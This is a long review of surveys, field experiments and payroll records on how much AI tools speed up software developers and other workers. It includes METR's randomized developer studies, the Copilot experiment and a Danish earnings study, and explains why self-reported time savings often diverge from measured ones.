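Two surveys of software developers have seemingly conflicting results on whether AI helps at all. In *An Empirical Study of Generative AI Adoption in Software Engineering*, Giray, Demirörs and colleagues (2025) surveyed 204 practitioners in 38 countries between May and November 2025. Of the 162 who used generative AI, most often ChatGPT, about 95% perceived a gain in productivity. Asked how long they now spent on an activity that used to take eight hours, 27% said two hours, 43% said four and 26% said six. The average is a little over four hours, or about 1.9 times as fast.

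Afroz, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The Fast and Spurious*, surveyed 415 developers contacted through 56 open-source communities. They asked about 20 aspects of work in five areas: satisfaction, performance, activity, communication and efficiency. In every area the median score fell within the range they label "no change", both for developers who used AI often and for those who used it sometimes, rarely or never.

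Most of the disagreement comes from differences in the questions. Giray and colleagues asked people to name an activity they used AI for, then how much faster that activity had become. Afroz and colleagues also asked about activities such as meetings and email, and about nine in ten developers reported no change in the time they spent in meetings. A developer who used to spend ten hours a week coding and now does the same coding in five could truthfully say in the first survey that an eight-hour job takes four hours, and in the second that most of their work is the same as before.

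Some large changes are also hard to see in the scores by area, because the scores combine them with items on which little changed, such as how often tests pass. Among frequent users in the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 73% said they changed more lines of code per day and 56% said they completed more work items. The satisfaction items are even harder to interpret, because respondents said whether they agreed with statements such as that their workload is manageable, and a neutral answer doesn't mean that AI changed nothing.

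Surveys of other occupations show the same unevenness when they ask about activities separately. *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (Kemp, 2026) reports that frequent AI users in a Gallup survey spend less time searching and writing, but most see no change in collaboration or mental effort.

### Anthropic's survey of its own staff

In August 2025, when its best models were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers. On average, they said they used Claude in 59% of their work and that it made them 50% more productive. They put the figures for 12 months earlier at 28% and 20%. One in seven reported a current gain of more than 100%.

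Anthropic sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in large gains, and its staff have early access to new models and are unusually skilled at using them. It also published less flattering answers. More than half of respondents said they could "fully delegate" no more than 20% of their work. Some spent much longer on certain tasks with Claude because they had to clean up its code or work to understand code they had not written.

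Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* asked people how much more they got done in the same time, which is closer to a measure of output than of hours saved. They could choose from six brackets for gains, one for no significant change and one for getting less done. The question did not cover the value of the extra output, and METR guesses that people answering Anthropic's surveys count tasks they would not have done without AI.

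Anthropic's respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise. Since 59% of their work involved Claude, this suggests that about 16% of all their work was new. If that new work made up 16% of output and was worth half as much as the rest, a 50% increase in output would be a 38% increase in value. Its actual worth could be lower or higher than half, since it included dashboards, documentation and small fixes, some of which may save time later.

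The survey's comments on skill, which are less well known than its figures, came largely from interviews with 53 of the respondents. Many felt that their skills had broadened. For instance, engineers who normally work on parts of a system that users don't see were building user interfaces. Some also said that quick experiments helped them learn faster.

Others felt that they were learning less. One said that when output comes so easily, "it gets harder and harder to actually take the time to learn something". Another said that engineers who look for the cause of a fault by hand learn how the whole system works, because they read a lot of code that turns out to be irrelevant, and that they lose this when Claude goes straight to the cause.

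Anthropic describes a "paradox of supervision" in which people need coding skill to supervise Claude, but relying on Claude may erode that skill. One senior engineer felt safe because years of unaided work had taught them what a good answer looks like, but thought a beginner would have to make a deliberate effort to learn this. Some engineers occasionally did tasks without Claude to stay in practice. Others were unconcerned, including one who admitted to losing skills but said "I just don't need them anymore". Anthropic did not test anyone's skill, so it knows which losses engineers notice or fear, but not how large any losses are.

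### Executives and their staff

The widest gap in reported time savings is between executives and staff outside management. Section's *The AI Proficiency Report* (2026) covers 5,000 knowledge workers at companies with at least 1,000 employees in the US, the UK and Canada. Overall, 24% said AI saved them no time, 44% less than four hours a week and 32% four hours or more. The Wall Street Journal reported the breakdown by seniority. According to Landymore, in *Workers Say AI Is Useless*, 40% of staff outside management said AI saved them no time, compared with 2% of executives, and 2% of those staff said it saved more than 12 hours a week, compared with 19% of executives.

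Section sells software and services that help companies get their employees to use AI. A finding that executives are pleased while their staff save little time suits its business, because it suggests that companies have bought the tools but still need help getting staff to use them. This is a reason to be cautious about Section's interpretation of the gap, though it doesn't make the answers false.

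Some of the gap is probably real. Section's press release *85% of Enterprise Employees Aren’t Using AI to Drive Business Value* reports that staff who manage nobody are 48% less likely than top executives to have access to AI tools and 54% less likely to receive training. Executives may also have more work that suits a chatbot, such as summarising documents and drafting messages, and they can pass the checking to someone else. If an executive saves an hour by sending out an unchecked draft and an assistant spends an hour correcting it, the two will give different but accurate answers.

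The gap looks smaller among people who use AI regularly. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 60% of leaders, 52% of managers and 42% of white-collar staff without management roles said they saved at least eight hours a week. BCG advises companies on AI, and its figures are higher than those in the Northeastern University survey, where 9% of all workers, or about 20% of those who used AI at least monthly, reported saving that much.

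Executives also judge their organisations' progress with AI more favourably than workers do. *Australian executives & workers split on AI progress* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a survey of 1,000 people by Asana, which sells work-management software. Executives scored their organisations' use of AI at 75 out of 100, while workers scored it at 58. The gap was about 23 points in organisations with 1,000 or more employees and 12 in smaller ones, perhaps because executives in large organisations see less of the daily work.

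But people who view AI favourably do not always think it has improved their firm's results. Nine in ten executives said that AI had not raised productivity (Fortune, *90% of executives say AI hasn't boosted productivity*, 2026). An executive can believe that AI saves them a day a week and still see no change in the company's output.

### Six sources of error

The first difficulty is estimating how long the work would have taken without AI. Landymore quotes Dan Hiester, an engineer who expected one task to take half an hour with AI but spent an afternoon on it, then took 20 minutes to finish another that should have taken days. Hiester described "a complete reset" in how to estimate time. Such errors can go either way and partly cancel out in a large survey, but METR's experiment in early 2025 found that developers' errors were strongly skewed towards overestimating the benefit. Lost skill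 would further increase the savings people report. Someone who has become slower without AI will correctly say that it now saves them more time, although part of that saving only makes up for the decline.

Asking workers how much productivity they would lose without generative AI, instead of how much they gain with it, may produce smaller estimates. In Rethink Priorities' *LLM industry survey* (2025), technology workers expected only modest falls in productivity if they could no longer use language models. The same effect is a smaller percentage when expressed as a loss, since a worker who is 50% more productive with the tools would be 33% less productive without them. But half of the respondents used the tools for two hours a week or less, so light use could explain their answers equally well.

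People overstate the time AI saves them when they remember how quickly the draft appeared but forget how long they spent checking it. Among developers who described their difficulties to Giray and colleagues, 26% mentioned the burden of reviewing AI output. In the survey by Afroz and colleagues, 84% of frequent users said that AI had not reduced the time they spent reviewing code. One respondent wrote that AI got them 70% of the way in minutes, but that the last 30% took nearly as long as the whole job used to. These answers show that checking takes time, but not how often people leave it out of their estimates.

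People may also mistake easier work for faster work, which would inflate their estimates of time saved. Anthropic's staff said that 44% of their Claude-assisted work was on tasks they would not have enjoyed, and an hour of tedious work can feel longer than an hour spent watching an agent do it. The evidence for this is indirect, and AI does not make work feel easier for everyone. Most of Gallup's frequent users reported no change in mental effort, and more than 60% of the frequent users in the survey by Afroz and colleagues felt exhausted by work. Where checking is tiring, people could mistake harder work for slower work and underestimate the time they save.

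When people switch between tasks in response to AI, the time they save is larger than the gain in value. Cunningham (2025) explains that when people can readily swap one task for another, estimates based on how they divide their time after adopting AI overstate the benefit, while estimates based on how they divided it before understate it. Researchers who know both divisions of time can estimate how readily people switch and calculate the overall gain. However, AI sometimes lets a person do valuable work they could not have done otherwise, and asking about hours may leave out most of its value.

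Pressure to please an employer usually raises reported gains. Anthropic asked for respondents' names in the first item of its questionnaire, and acknowledges that staff may have exaggerated the benefits of their employer's product. This pressure may be spreading. *Bosses say using AI has shrunk their working day* (Cawley, 2026) reports that bosses now treat AI as a matter for staff appraisals. Workers can also have a reason to hide the time they save. In the Northeastern survey, many people in workplaces where AI was common said their employer had come to expect more work. Both pressures should be weaker in an anonymous survey by an outside organisation.

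Finally, enthusiasts are more likely to use AI, and probably more likely to answer questions about it. METR found larger reported gains among people who used AI more. Lazer and colleagues found that 51% of workers who used AI at least monthly thought it was making people in their line of work more productive, compared with 10% of other workers. A sample with too many enthusiasts will therefore give higher answers than the workforce as a whole would. Anthropic points out that strong critics may also be keen to reply, which would offset some of this. METR's staff were far more likely to respond than the strangers it emailed, and they gave the lowest answers. Enthusiasm among the strangers who replied could explain this difference, but so could METR's own explanations.

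### METR's case for surveys

METR accepts that people struggle with these questions but still recommends asking them, because surveys are cheap and easy to run inside AI companies and the alternatives also have problems. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks, favour work that is easy to grade. Experiments are expensive, and the expense grows as the tasks people would have to do without AI get longer. Records of everyday use are plentiful but subject to selection effects.

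METR also warns against assuming that surveys exaggerate because they report larger gains than experiments do. Most of the relevant experiments date from 2024 or earlier, and most of the surveys from 2025 or later, when the tools were much better.

It suggests shortening its questionnaire, since many participants complained of fatigue, and surveying the same people again to see whether the 2.5x they predicted for March 2027 matches what they report then. It also suggests that researchers could take away some participants' AI tools for a month to make the question about salary more than hypothetical.

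METR's other main recommendation is to ask managers, or staff who study productivity, about the value of other people's work, in the hope that their answers will be less biased. The surveys of executives give some reason to doubt that managers would be less biased, but those surveys asked executives about their own hours or the company as a whole. A manager who compares a particular employee's work before and after AI has more evidence to draw on.

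## Experiments that compared felt speed with measured speed

In the best-known test of whether people can judge their own speed with AI, METR ran an experiment with software developers between February and June 2025. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports that the developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI. They had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and at the end of the study they believed it had cut it by 20%.

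### METR's experiment in early 2025

The 16 developers worked on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. On average, they had contributed to their project for five years, and the projects had more than a million lines of code. Each developer listed real work their project needed, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and forecast how long each task would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly assigned each task, with equal odds, to allow or prohibit AI. This resulted in 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 with it prohibited.

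On tasks where AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. They most often used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Claude 3.7 Sonnet. These were among the best models in February and March 2025, when the developers did most of the tasks.

Earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or submitted changes, which can both rise without more work getting done. METR's developers described each task before they knew whether they could use AI for it, so they could not choose different tasks in response.

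Developers logged their working time on each task, including time spent revising the code after a colleague reviewed it. They usually recorded their screens too, so the researchers could check the logs. On tasks with recordings, the slowdown was 24% by the developers' logs and 25% by the length of the recordings. The developers could therefore measure their time quite well, but they misjudged how their speed with AI compared with their speed without it.

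That comparison came from one survey question at the end of the study, in which developers estimated by what factor AI had changed the time they took. An answer of 2 meant twice as fast, and 0.5 meant half as fast. Exit interviews took place up to about six weeks after a developer's last task, so some developers may have answered from faded memories.

Tasks with AI took 34% longer in the raw averages, but they also happened to be slightly harder. Developers had forecast an average of 116 minutes without AI for those tasks and 106 for the others. To correct for this, the researchers fitted the model

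log T = α + β·AI + δ·log F + ε

where T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, F is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the model leaves unexplained. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1, so a β of about 0.17 gives the 19%.

METR reports a 95% confidence interval (roughly the range of effects compatible with the data) of 2% to 39% longer, or 102 to 139 minutes for the 100-minute task. The slowdown is therefore fairly uncertain, and one of the paper's alternative methods, which also allows for chance in who took part, gives a somewhat wider interval. The misjudgement is much better established, because even if the task really took 102 minutes, a belief that it took 80 is far too low.

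Outside experts made less accurate forecasts than the participants. The researchers described the study to 34 economists and 54 machine-learning specialists and offered them money for accurate forecasts. The economists predicted that AI would cut completion time by 39%, and the machine-learning specialists predicted 38%.

### Why the developers were slower and did not notice

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown. They found evidence for five, evidence against six, and mixed evidence or none for the other ten. They warn against relying heavily on any single explanation, because the study was too small to test so many.

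One of the five factors is that the projects were large and old, and developers said that AI performed badly on them. One reported that it "introduced as many errors as it fixed" during a large reorganisation of code. Another factor is that the developers already knew their projects very well, which left less for AI to add. They slowed down more on the kinds of task they had often done before.

A related explanation is that much of what the developers knew was not written down. One said AI behaved like a new contributor and made edits in the wrong places. Another knew that a line had to stay because of an old compatibility problem, and found this kind of knowledge hard to pass on to the model.

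AI was also unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of Cursor's suggestions. Three-quarters said they read every line of AI code they used, and 56% said they often had to make major changes to it. One said he "wasted at least an hour" trying to solve a problem with AI before discarding the changes and doing the work by hand.

The researchers paid people to label what developers were doing in 143 hours of screen recordings, and used 84 of those hours in the analysis. With AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They instead spent time writing prompts, waiting for output (about 4% of their time) and reviewing or cleaning up the results (about 9%). They were also idle somewhat more often. The labelled recordings came disproportionately from short tasks, so the shares may differ for longer ones.

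The last of the five explanations is over-optimism. The developers did not have to use AI, so any who noticed that it was slowing them down could have stopped. If all of them had noticed, there should have been little or no slowdown. Their over-optimism was therefore probably one of the causes of the slowdown.

Developers may also have mistaken easier work for faster work. One said that working with AI "felt like less effort", but another noticed no difference. After the study, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor, which suggests that they got something from it besides speed. Becker and colleagues say it is unclear whether the developers were trading speed for ease.

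The developers overestimated the time AI would save throughout, but they had a fair idea of where it would help more and where it would help less. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated well with the actual times, at 0.64 with AI and 0.59 without it. AI did not slow them down on the tasks where they expected it to save a third of the time or more, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

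### Objections to the slowdown

The study included only 16 developers, and they were not a random sample. About three-quarters were slower with AI and a quarter were faster. The large number of tasks makes the average for these 16 people more precise, but it does not make them representative of other developers. Becker and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show that AI slows down most developers, or that it would still slow down these developers once the tools improved.

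The researchers also agree that the developers were working on unusually familiar code, and offer this as one explanation for their results. They expect AI to help much more on small, new projects or in code that a developer has never seen. Even in this study, one developer who had never used Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically at certain points when a programmer saves or shares code, thought the task would have taken three more hours without AI.

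The most debated objection is that AI tools take a long time to learn. Simon Willison, a programmer and widely read blogger, pointed out that 56% of the participants had never used Cursor before. His first reaction was that the study had mainly measured people who were just starting to learn a new tool.

Nate Rush, one of the study's lead researchers, gave several replies, which Willison published:

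- Some earlier experiments had found that AI made developers faster even though the participants had no more experience with their tools, so inexperience does not explain why METR's result was different.
- More than 90% of the developers had used language models before, and Cursor is easy to pick up for anyone who knows the popular editor on which it is based.
- The experts who forecast the result knew how experienced the developers were, and were still far too optimistic.
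- Long experience with AI might make developers worse at working without it, which would inflate the measured benefit.

Rush agreed that some skills might take hundreds of hours to acquire, and that the study provided little evidence about those. There is little data on this point. One developer with more than 50 hours of experience with Cursor was about 25% faster with AI, which at first seemed to support Willison. After the paper appeared, a second developer told the researchers they had misreported their own experience and had used Cursor for more than 100 hours. AI had slowed that developer down. Including them reduces the average speedup among developers with more than 50 hours of experience to about zero. Excluding up to the first eight tasks each developer did with AI made little difference to the study's result.

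Willison agreed that it was a mistake to settle on a single explanation but admitted that he could not resist choosing one, the developers' deep knowledge of their own code.

The choice of tasks may also have biased the result. Researchers asked developers to break up large pieces of work, if possible into tasks of two hours or less, and one developer said that his tasks were his usual ones but "sampled from the small end". The study also left out design discussions and reviews of other people's code. The direction of any bias is unclear, because small, well-defined tasks suit both AI and an expert working alone.

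Developers might have done more on each task when they had AI, so longer times would not mean lower productivity. They did write 47% more code relative to the forecast length of the task, but that difference could easily be due to chance, and more code is not necessarily more work. Developers who said AI had led them to expand their tasks were also slowed down less than the others. If expanded tasks explained the longer times, they should have been slowed down more.

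Finally, heavy users of AI may have chosen not to take part because they would have had to do half of their tasks without it. None of the developers raised this during recruitment, but one said after the study that it would probably stop them from taking part again. This selection effect became the main problem in METR's next experiment.

### The follow-up in late 2025

METR began a second experiment in August 2025, as coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among developers. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones supplied more than 800 tasks. The new developers came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and newer ones. In *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust the experiment to measure the effect of AI.

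| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval | Minutes for a 100-minute task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% | 119 |
| Returning developers, late 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% | 82 |
| New developers, late 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% | 96 |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either group. The drop from 119 minutes to 82 may be smaller than it looks, because the two intervals overlap slightly and six of the original 16 developers are missing from the second figure.

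METR thinks the true gain was probably larger than these figures, because the people and tasks with the most to gain were the likeliest to be missing. This happened in several steps:

1. METR invited developers to join, on the condition that they do about half of their tasks without AI. More of them than before refused, particularly those who expected the most from AI. One of the original developers felt torn about the invitation and wrote, "I really like using AI!"
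2. Those who joined chose which tasks to submit. Between 30% and 50% said they held some back because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.
3. After the coin flip, some developers were less likely to finish the tasks on which they could not use AI. One finished none of them. If people mostly abandoned the longest tasks, the remaining ones would make work without AI look quicker than it was.

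A made-up example shows how much the second step can matter. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take 100 minutes by hand. With AI, five of them take 95 minutes and five take 40, so AI cuts the total time by about a third. If the developer keeps four of the 40-minute tasks out of the experiment, the remaining six take an average of 86 minutes with AI, and even a perfectly run experiment would find a saving of only 14%.

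The missing developers and tasks are those for which expectations of AI were highest. In the first experiment, developers' expectations were much too high, but AI still did best on the tasks where they expected most from it. METR's argument depends only on this second finding, so the developers' overoptimism doesn't undermine it. METR also says that selection seems to have affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits how far off the estimates can be.

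Agents also made tasks harder to time. If a developer gives an agent a task, works on something else for 40 minutes and then spends 10 minutes checking the result, the developer could record the task as taking 10 minutes or 50. Some developers said the quality of the finished work differed when they used AI, for instance in how much documentation or testing they added.

METR concludes that AI was probably speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase. It says some developers reported very high speed gains, but again warns that such reports can be unreliable. It gives no average of these reports to compare with the measured times, so the second experiment cannot show whether developers had become better at judging their own speed.

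METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a November 2026 pilot that did not ask anyone to give up AI. METR randomly assigned participants to use Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5, and gave each of them eight hours of active working time to make the same model-training script run faster. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed gain of 1.8x. This figure compares two AI models, and the gain over working without AI could be much larger.

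### Copilot users who guessed too low

People do not always overestimate how much AI speeds them up. *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues, 2023) describes a May and June 2022 experiment with GitHub Copilot, an early assistant that suggests code as a programmer types. The researchers hired 95 freelance programmers, gave Copilot to 45 of them at random, and asked everyone to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as possible. The program had to pass 12 automatic tests, and faster programmers earned more.

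Participants who finished the task took 71 minutes on average with Copilot and 161 without it, a reduction of 55.8%. Copilot users afterwards estimated that it had raised their productivity by 35% on average, which Peng and colleagues call an underestimate.

The two percentages measure different things, and the gap between them grows when they are converted to the same measure. Finishing in 71 minutes instead of 161 means working 2.26 times as fast, a productivity gain of 126%. A productivity gain of 35% would cut the time by only 26%. Some respondents may have meant that the task took 35% less time, in which case there would still be a gap, but a smaller one.

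The experiment was small, and its confidence interval for the reduction in time runs from 21% to 89%. Both 26% and 35% fall inside that range, so the users' guess may have been nearly right.

The programmers without Copilot also estimated a gain of 35% after watching a one-minute video about it, the same average as those who had used it for an hour or more. Each programmer did the task only once, either with Copilot or without it, so the users could not compare their own times with and without it. Their estimates may reflect what programmers in 2022 generally thought of such tools more than what they noticed while using one.

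Five of the 45 programmers in the Copilot group started without it because they had not finished signing up, which would tend to make the measured gain too small. But the task was short and self-contained, and Becker and colleagues suspect that models' training data included many similar programs. Two of the four researchers worked for GitHub, which sells Copilot, and a third worked for Microsoft, which owns GitHub.

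Later studies of broader groups have all found smaller gains, according to *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI. For example, in *How much does AI impact development speed?* (2024), Paradis, Grey and colleagues randomly gave AI features to some of 96 Google engineers working on a complex task in summer 2024. They estimate that AI cut the time spent on the task by about 21%, with a wide margin of uncertainty.

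Studies have also measured gains outside programming. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) point to substantial evidence that AI can raise productivity on specific tasks, and cite two of the most influential studies: Noy and Zhang's (2023) experiment on professional writing and Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond's (2025) study of customer-support staff. Becker and colleagues note that in both of these studies, among others, less experienced workers tended to benefit most, which narrowed the gap with their colleagues. METR's experiment fits this pattern, since its developers were experts in exactly the work they were doing.

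### Seconds saved on simple tasks

Outside programming, the closest comparison to METR's is a Stanford University study of tasks that take a minute or two. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used 24 simple tasks, such as adding two numbers, naming an Olympic medallist or editing text. One group predicted how long the tasks would take alone and with an AI chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned other people to do the tasks alone or with the chatbot, and timed them.

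| | Alone | With AI | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted time | 99.0 seconds | 43.3 seconds | 55.7 seconds |
| Measured time | 93.7 seconds | 86.2 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted almost correctly how long tasks would take them alone, but real tasks with AI took twice as long as they predicted. The measured time saving from AI was small enough to be due to chance. On the easier half of the tasks, AI made people about ten seconds slower.

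When the researchers asked about help from another person instead, people predicted a saving of only about 11 seconds, so optimism about help in general does not explain the error.

People working with AI spent most of their time using the chatbot. On average, they took 48.7 seconds to write their prompts and 37.6 seconds to read and deal with the answers. *Cognitive offloading and the speedup illusion in human-AI interaction* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a related study by the same team, found that the model took about three seconds to respond. The almost immediate answer that some people picture is therefore only a small part of the task.

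The related study tested 1,237 people, using GPT-4o as the chatbot, and found the same pattern. People accurately predicted how long they would take alone, but tasks with AI took almost a minute longer than they predicted. One logic problem took nearly two minutes longer with AI because the model's answers were long and hard to follow. People had expected AI to save them more than two minutes on that problem. AI sped up the harder tasks by an average of 26 seconds. People who used AI often were no better at predicting how much time it would save than people who seldom used it.

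AI also made the tasks feel easier, even though it did not make people faster on average. People who used it rated their effort 0.61 points lower on a seven-point scale. Yu and colleagues suggest that this may be one reason people expect AI to save time. The finding supports the idea that METR's developers thought they were faster because the work felt easier, although the tasks in this study were far simpler than theirs.

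These results compare one group's forecasts with another group's times, so they don't show whether people misremembered how long their own work took. Another experiment in *The efficiency-gain illusion* comes closer to testing this. Yu and colleagues randomly assigned people to do two tasks with AI or alone, then let them choose how to do two more easy ones. Those who had just used AI chose it for 44.5% of the later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others. The AI group was also less inclined to agree that the tasks would be quicker to do alone, when it should have been more inclined to agree if experience corrected the error.

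### The size and direction of the error

Converted to the same base of 100 minutes without AI, the three comparisons look like this:

| Experiment | Measured time with AI | Felt or predicted time with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022, Copilot | 44 | 65 to 74 |
| Becker and colleagues, early 2025, mostly Cursor | 119 | 80 |
| Yu and colleagues, published 2026, chatbot | 92 | 44 |

Programmers in the Copilot experiment underestimated their speed with AI, while participants in the other two experiments overestimated theirs. The programmers' beliefs in 2022 and 2025 were fairly similar, at 1.35 and 1.25 times their speed without AI, but the measured figures were 2.26 and 0.84. The St. Louis Fed's figures for spring 2026 also imply that US workers feel about 1.34 times as fast when they use AI.

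One possible explanation is that people answer mostly from a general impression of how much AI helps, and adjust it very little for the work they have just done. METR's developers expected to save 24% of their time and, after many hours of slower work, still thought they had saved 20%. The Copilot users gave the same answer as people who had only watched a video. If this explanation is right, people will overestimate the gain where AI helps them little and underestimate it where AI helps them a lot.

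Two small experiments cannot establish that, and the general impression has clearly changed since. In METR's survey of technical workers in early 2026, the median reported speed gain was 3x. In the 2025 experiment, developers overestimated their speed with AI by a factor of about 1.5 (1.25 ÷ 0.84). If the survey's respondents overestimated by the same proportion, their true speed gain would be about 2x, which is still large. But they had better tools and did different work, so their estimates may have been more or less accurate than those of the earlier developers.

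For the same reason, nobody can correct a self-report by subtracting a standard amount. The error was 39 minutes in every 100 for experts working on their own code with the tools of early 2025, and 48 seconds on tasks that take a minute and a half. Nobody has measured it for people using the agents of late 2026 on work that lasts days. Workers' opinions about which tasks AI helps with most are probably more reliable than their estimates of the total time saved, since the developers in METR's study ranked their tasks fairly well even though they were wrong about whether AI was saving them time.

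## Whether the gains appear in workplace records

Most experiments time single tasks, so they cannot show what happens to the saved time over a week. Records of pay, email and code can, at least partly. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), a large Danish study, links payroll records to workers' own answers. It found that in the two years after ChatGPT's release, pay grew no faster for chatbot users than for similar non-users, to within 2%.

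### Pay and hours in Denmark

Statistics Denmark, the national statistics office, invited 115,000 workers to each of two surveys, in late 2023 and late 2024. About 25,000 answered each time. They worked in occupations where chatbots seemed likely to help: teaching, software development, office clerical work, accounting, journalism, marketing, HR, law, financial advice, IT support and customer support. About 80% of chatbot users used ChatGPT. The invitations went to people listed in official registers, so the researchers could match every answer to monthly records of pay, hours and occupation. They also randomly varied the reward for taking part, to check whether people who needed more persuading gave different answers, and found that their results held.

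The study's first version, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), put users' reported time savings at 2.8% of their working hours. The 2026 version gives 3.0%, ranging from 0.7% for teachers to 6.1% for marketing professionals. Respondents chose a range for the minutes they saved on days they used a chatbot, and the researchers combined this with how often each respondent used one. Someone who reported saving 15 to 60 minutes on one day a week, for example, counts as saving 37.5 minutes, or 1.6% of a 40-hour week.

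The Danish average is about half the 5.4% that US users reported in November 2024, partly because the surveys define users differently. The Danish figure includes everyone who had ever used a chatbot for work, while the US figure covers only people who had used generative AI in the previous week. The typical Danish user used a chatbot every third or fourth day.

Danish users also reported saving more time than they spent with the chatbot, which took up only 2.2% of their hours. They saved about 76 minutes per hour of use, compared with roughly 20 minutes in the US survey. The two surveys may measure "use" differently. In Noy and Zhang's writing experiment, people typically spent three minutes before pasting in a large block of text, presumably from ChatGPT, and another 14 editing it, and they saved ten minutes overall. Counting only the first three minutes as AI use, rather than all 17, makes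 the time saved per hour of use more than five times as high.

Humlum and Vestergaard looked for an effect on pay using difference-in-differences. They took the change in users' earnings since ChatGPT came out in November 2022 and subtracted the change over the same months for non-users of similar age and experience in the same occupation. Comparing only late-2024 earnings would be misleading. Users then earned about 9% more than comparable non-users if their employer encouraged chatbot use and 4% more if it did not, but both gaps existed before ChatGPT.

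Neither gap changed after ChatGPT's release. The estimated effects on earnings, hours and hourly wages are all close to zero, and average effects above 2% can be ruled out. The paper's first version, which used records up to June 2024 instead of December, ruled out effects above 1%. The result also holds for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. None of the 11 occupations shows a significant effect, although the estimates for individual occupations are imprecise. At workplaces that encouraged chatbot use, total hours worked also did not change, to within 2%, so there is no sign that these employers needed fewer people.

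### Why a saving of 3% need not show up in pay

Small time savings are consistent with no visible effect on pay. The 2025 version of the study estimated that only 3% to 7% of users' productivity gains reached their pay. If a worker saves 3% of their hours and 5% of that gain reaches their pay, the increase is 0.15%, or 600 kroner a year on a salary of 400,000 kroner. Individual earnings vary far too much for anyone to detect an increase that small. If workers had received the whole gain, the researchers would have noticed the resulting pay rise of about 3%, but they could not have distinguished a rise of 1.5% from none.

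This arithmetic does not explain the unchanged pay of people who reported saving more than an hour a day. On the days they used a chatbot, they reported saving at least an eighth of their working time. Their employers may not have noticed the gain or may have kept it. Humlum and Vestergaard also suggest that some workers accept unchanged pay in exchange for easier or more interesting work, or that they overestimate the benefit. Rigid pay scales are unlikely to be the main reason, since the result is the same for teachers, whose pay is mostly set centrally, and software developers, who mostly negotiate their own.

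When asked directly in the survey, 97.7% of workers who used chatbots said these had not changed their earnings. People who report saving time are therefore not simply crediting AI with every kind of benefit.

The study does not measure output, and pay is a poor substitute for it. The researchers had company accounts only up to 2022, so they could not check whether firms that encouraged chatbots sold more or produced more per hour. Employers could have received 3% more work from every user for the same wages, and the Danish results would look the same. Recorded hours can also miss gains, because they include idle time.

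The comparison would also miss any effect on users and non-users alike that was equal in size. Humlum and Vestergaard think such effects were small. Almost all non-users reported no change in their earnings, and the 11 occupations kept a stable share of about 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark.

One change did appear in the records by December 2024, when chatbot users were more likely than non-users to have moved into a new occupation. Earnings grew 12 percentage points faster for those who moved than for other employed Danes. Chatbots may have helped them do unfamiliar work, but people starting a new job may also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. Because the comparison is with the whole workforce rather than with other people who changed occupation, part of the 12-point difference is probably what people gain from changing jobs with or without AI.

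### The new tasks

Some of the saved time went into new work that came from using chatbots. About 8% of users reported entirely new tasks where their employer had not promoted chatbots, compared with about 17% where the employer had. People who reported larger time savings were also more likely to report new tasks.

Humlum and Vestergaard sorted workers' descriptions of their new AI-related tasks. About 42% of the tasks involved producing something, such as drafts, ideas or data analyses. Another 35% involved reviewing AI output or making sure its use followed the rules, and about 26% involved fitting chatbots into existing work, for instance by writing a usage policy. So more than half of the new tasks involved supervising or introducing the tool. These are shares of tasks, not hours, so they don't show how much of the saved time the new work took up.

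Chatbots also created work for people who did not use them and so had saved no time. About 4% of non-users reported such work. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, 10% did, mostly because they had to monitor and respond to their students' use.

### Email, meetings and documents

Email logs reflect what people do with AI more closely than pay does. *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,137 office workers at 66 firms during the early rollout of Microsoft 365 Copilot, around 2023. This assistant works inside Outlook, Teams and Word, and is separate from the GitHub Copilot that programmers use. The researchers randomly chose who got it and compared the two groups' logs for six months.

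Before the experiment, the average worker spent 11.7 hours a week on email. Workers with access to Copilot cut this by an average of 1.3 hours. The reduction was two hours for the 80% who used Copilot in the second half of the experiment, and 3.6 hours for regular users.

The figures differ mainly because of who counts as a user. Some people who received Copilot hardly used it, so the researchers divided the average reduction by the share who used it regularly, which the two estimates for the whole period imply was about 36% (1.29 ÷ 3.56). This assumes that only regular users saved time. If occasional users also saved some, 3.6 hours is too high. The 1.3-hour average doesn't depend on that assumption and is the best guide to what an employer would get from handing out licences.

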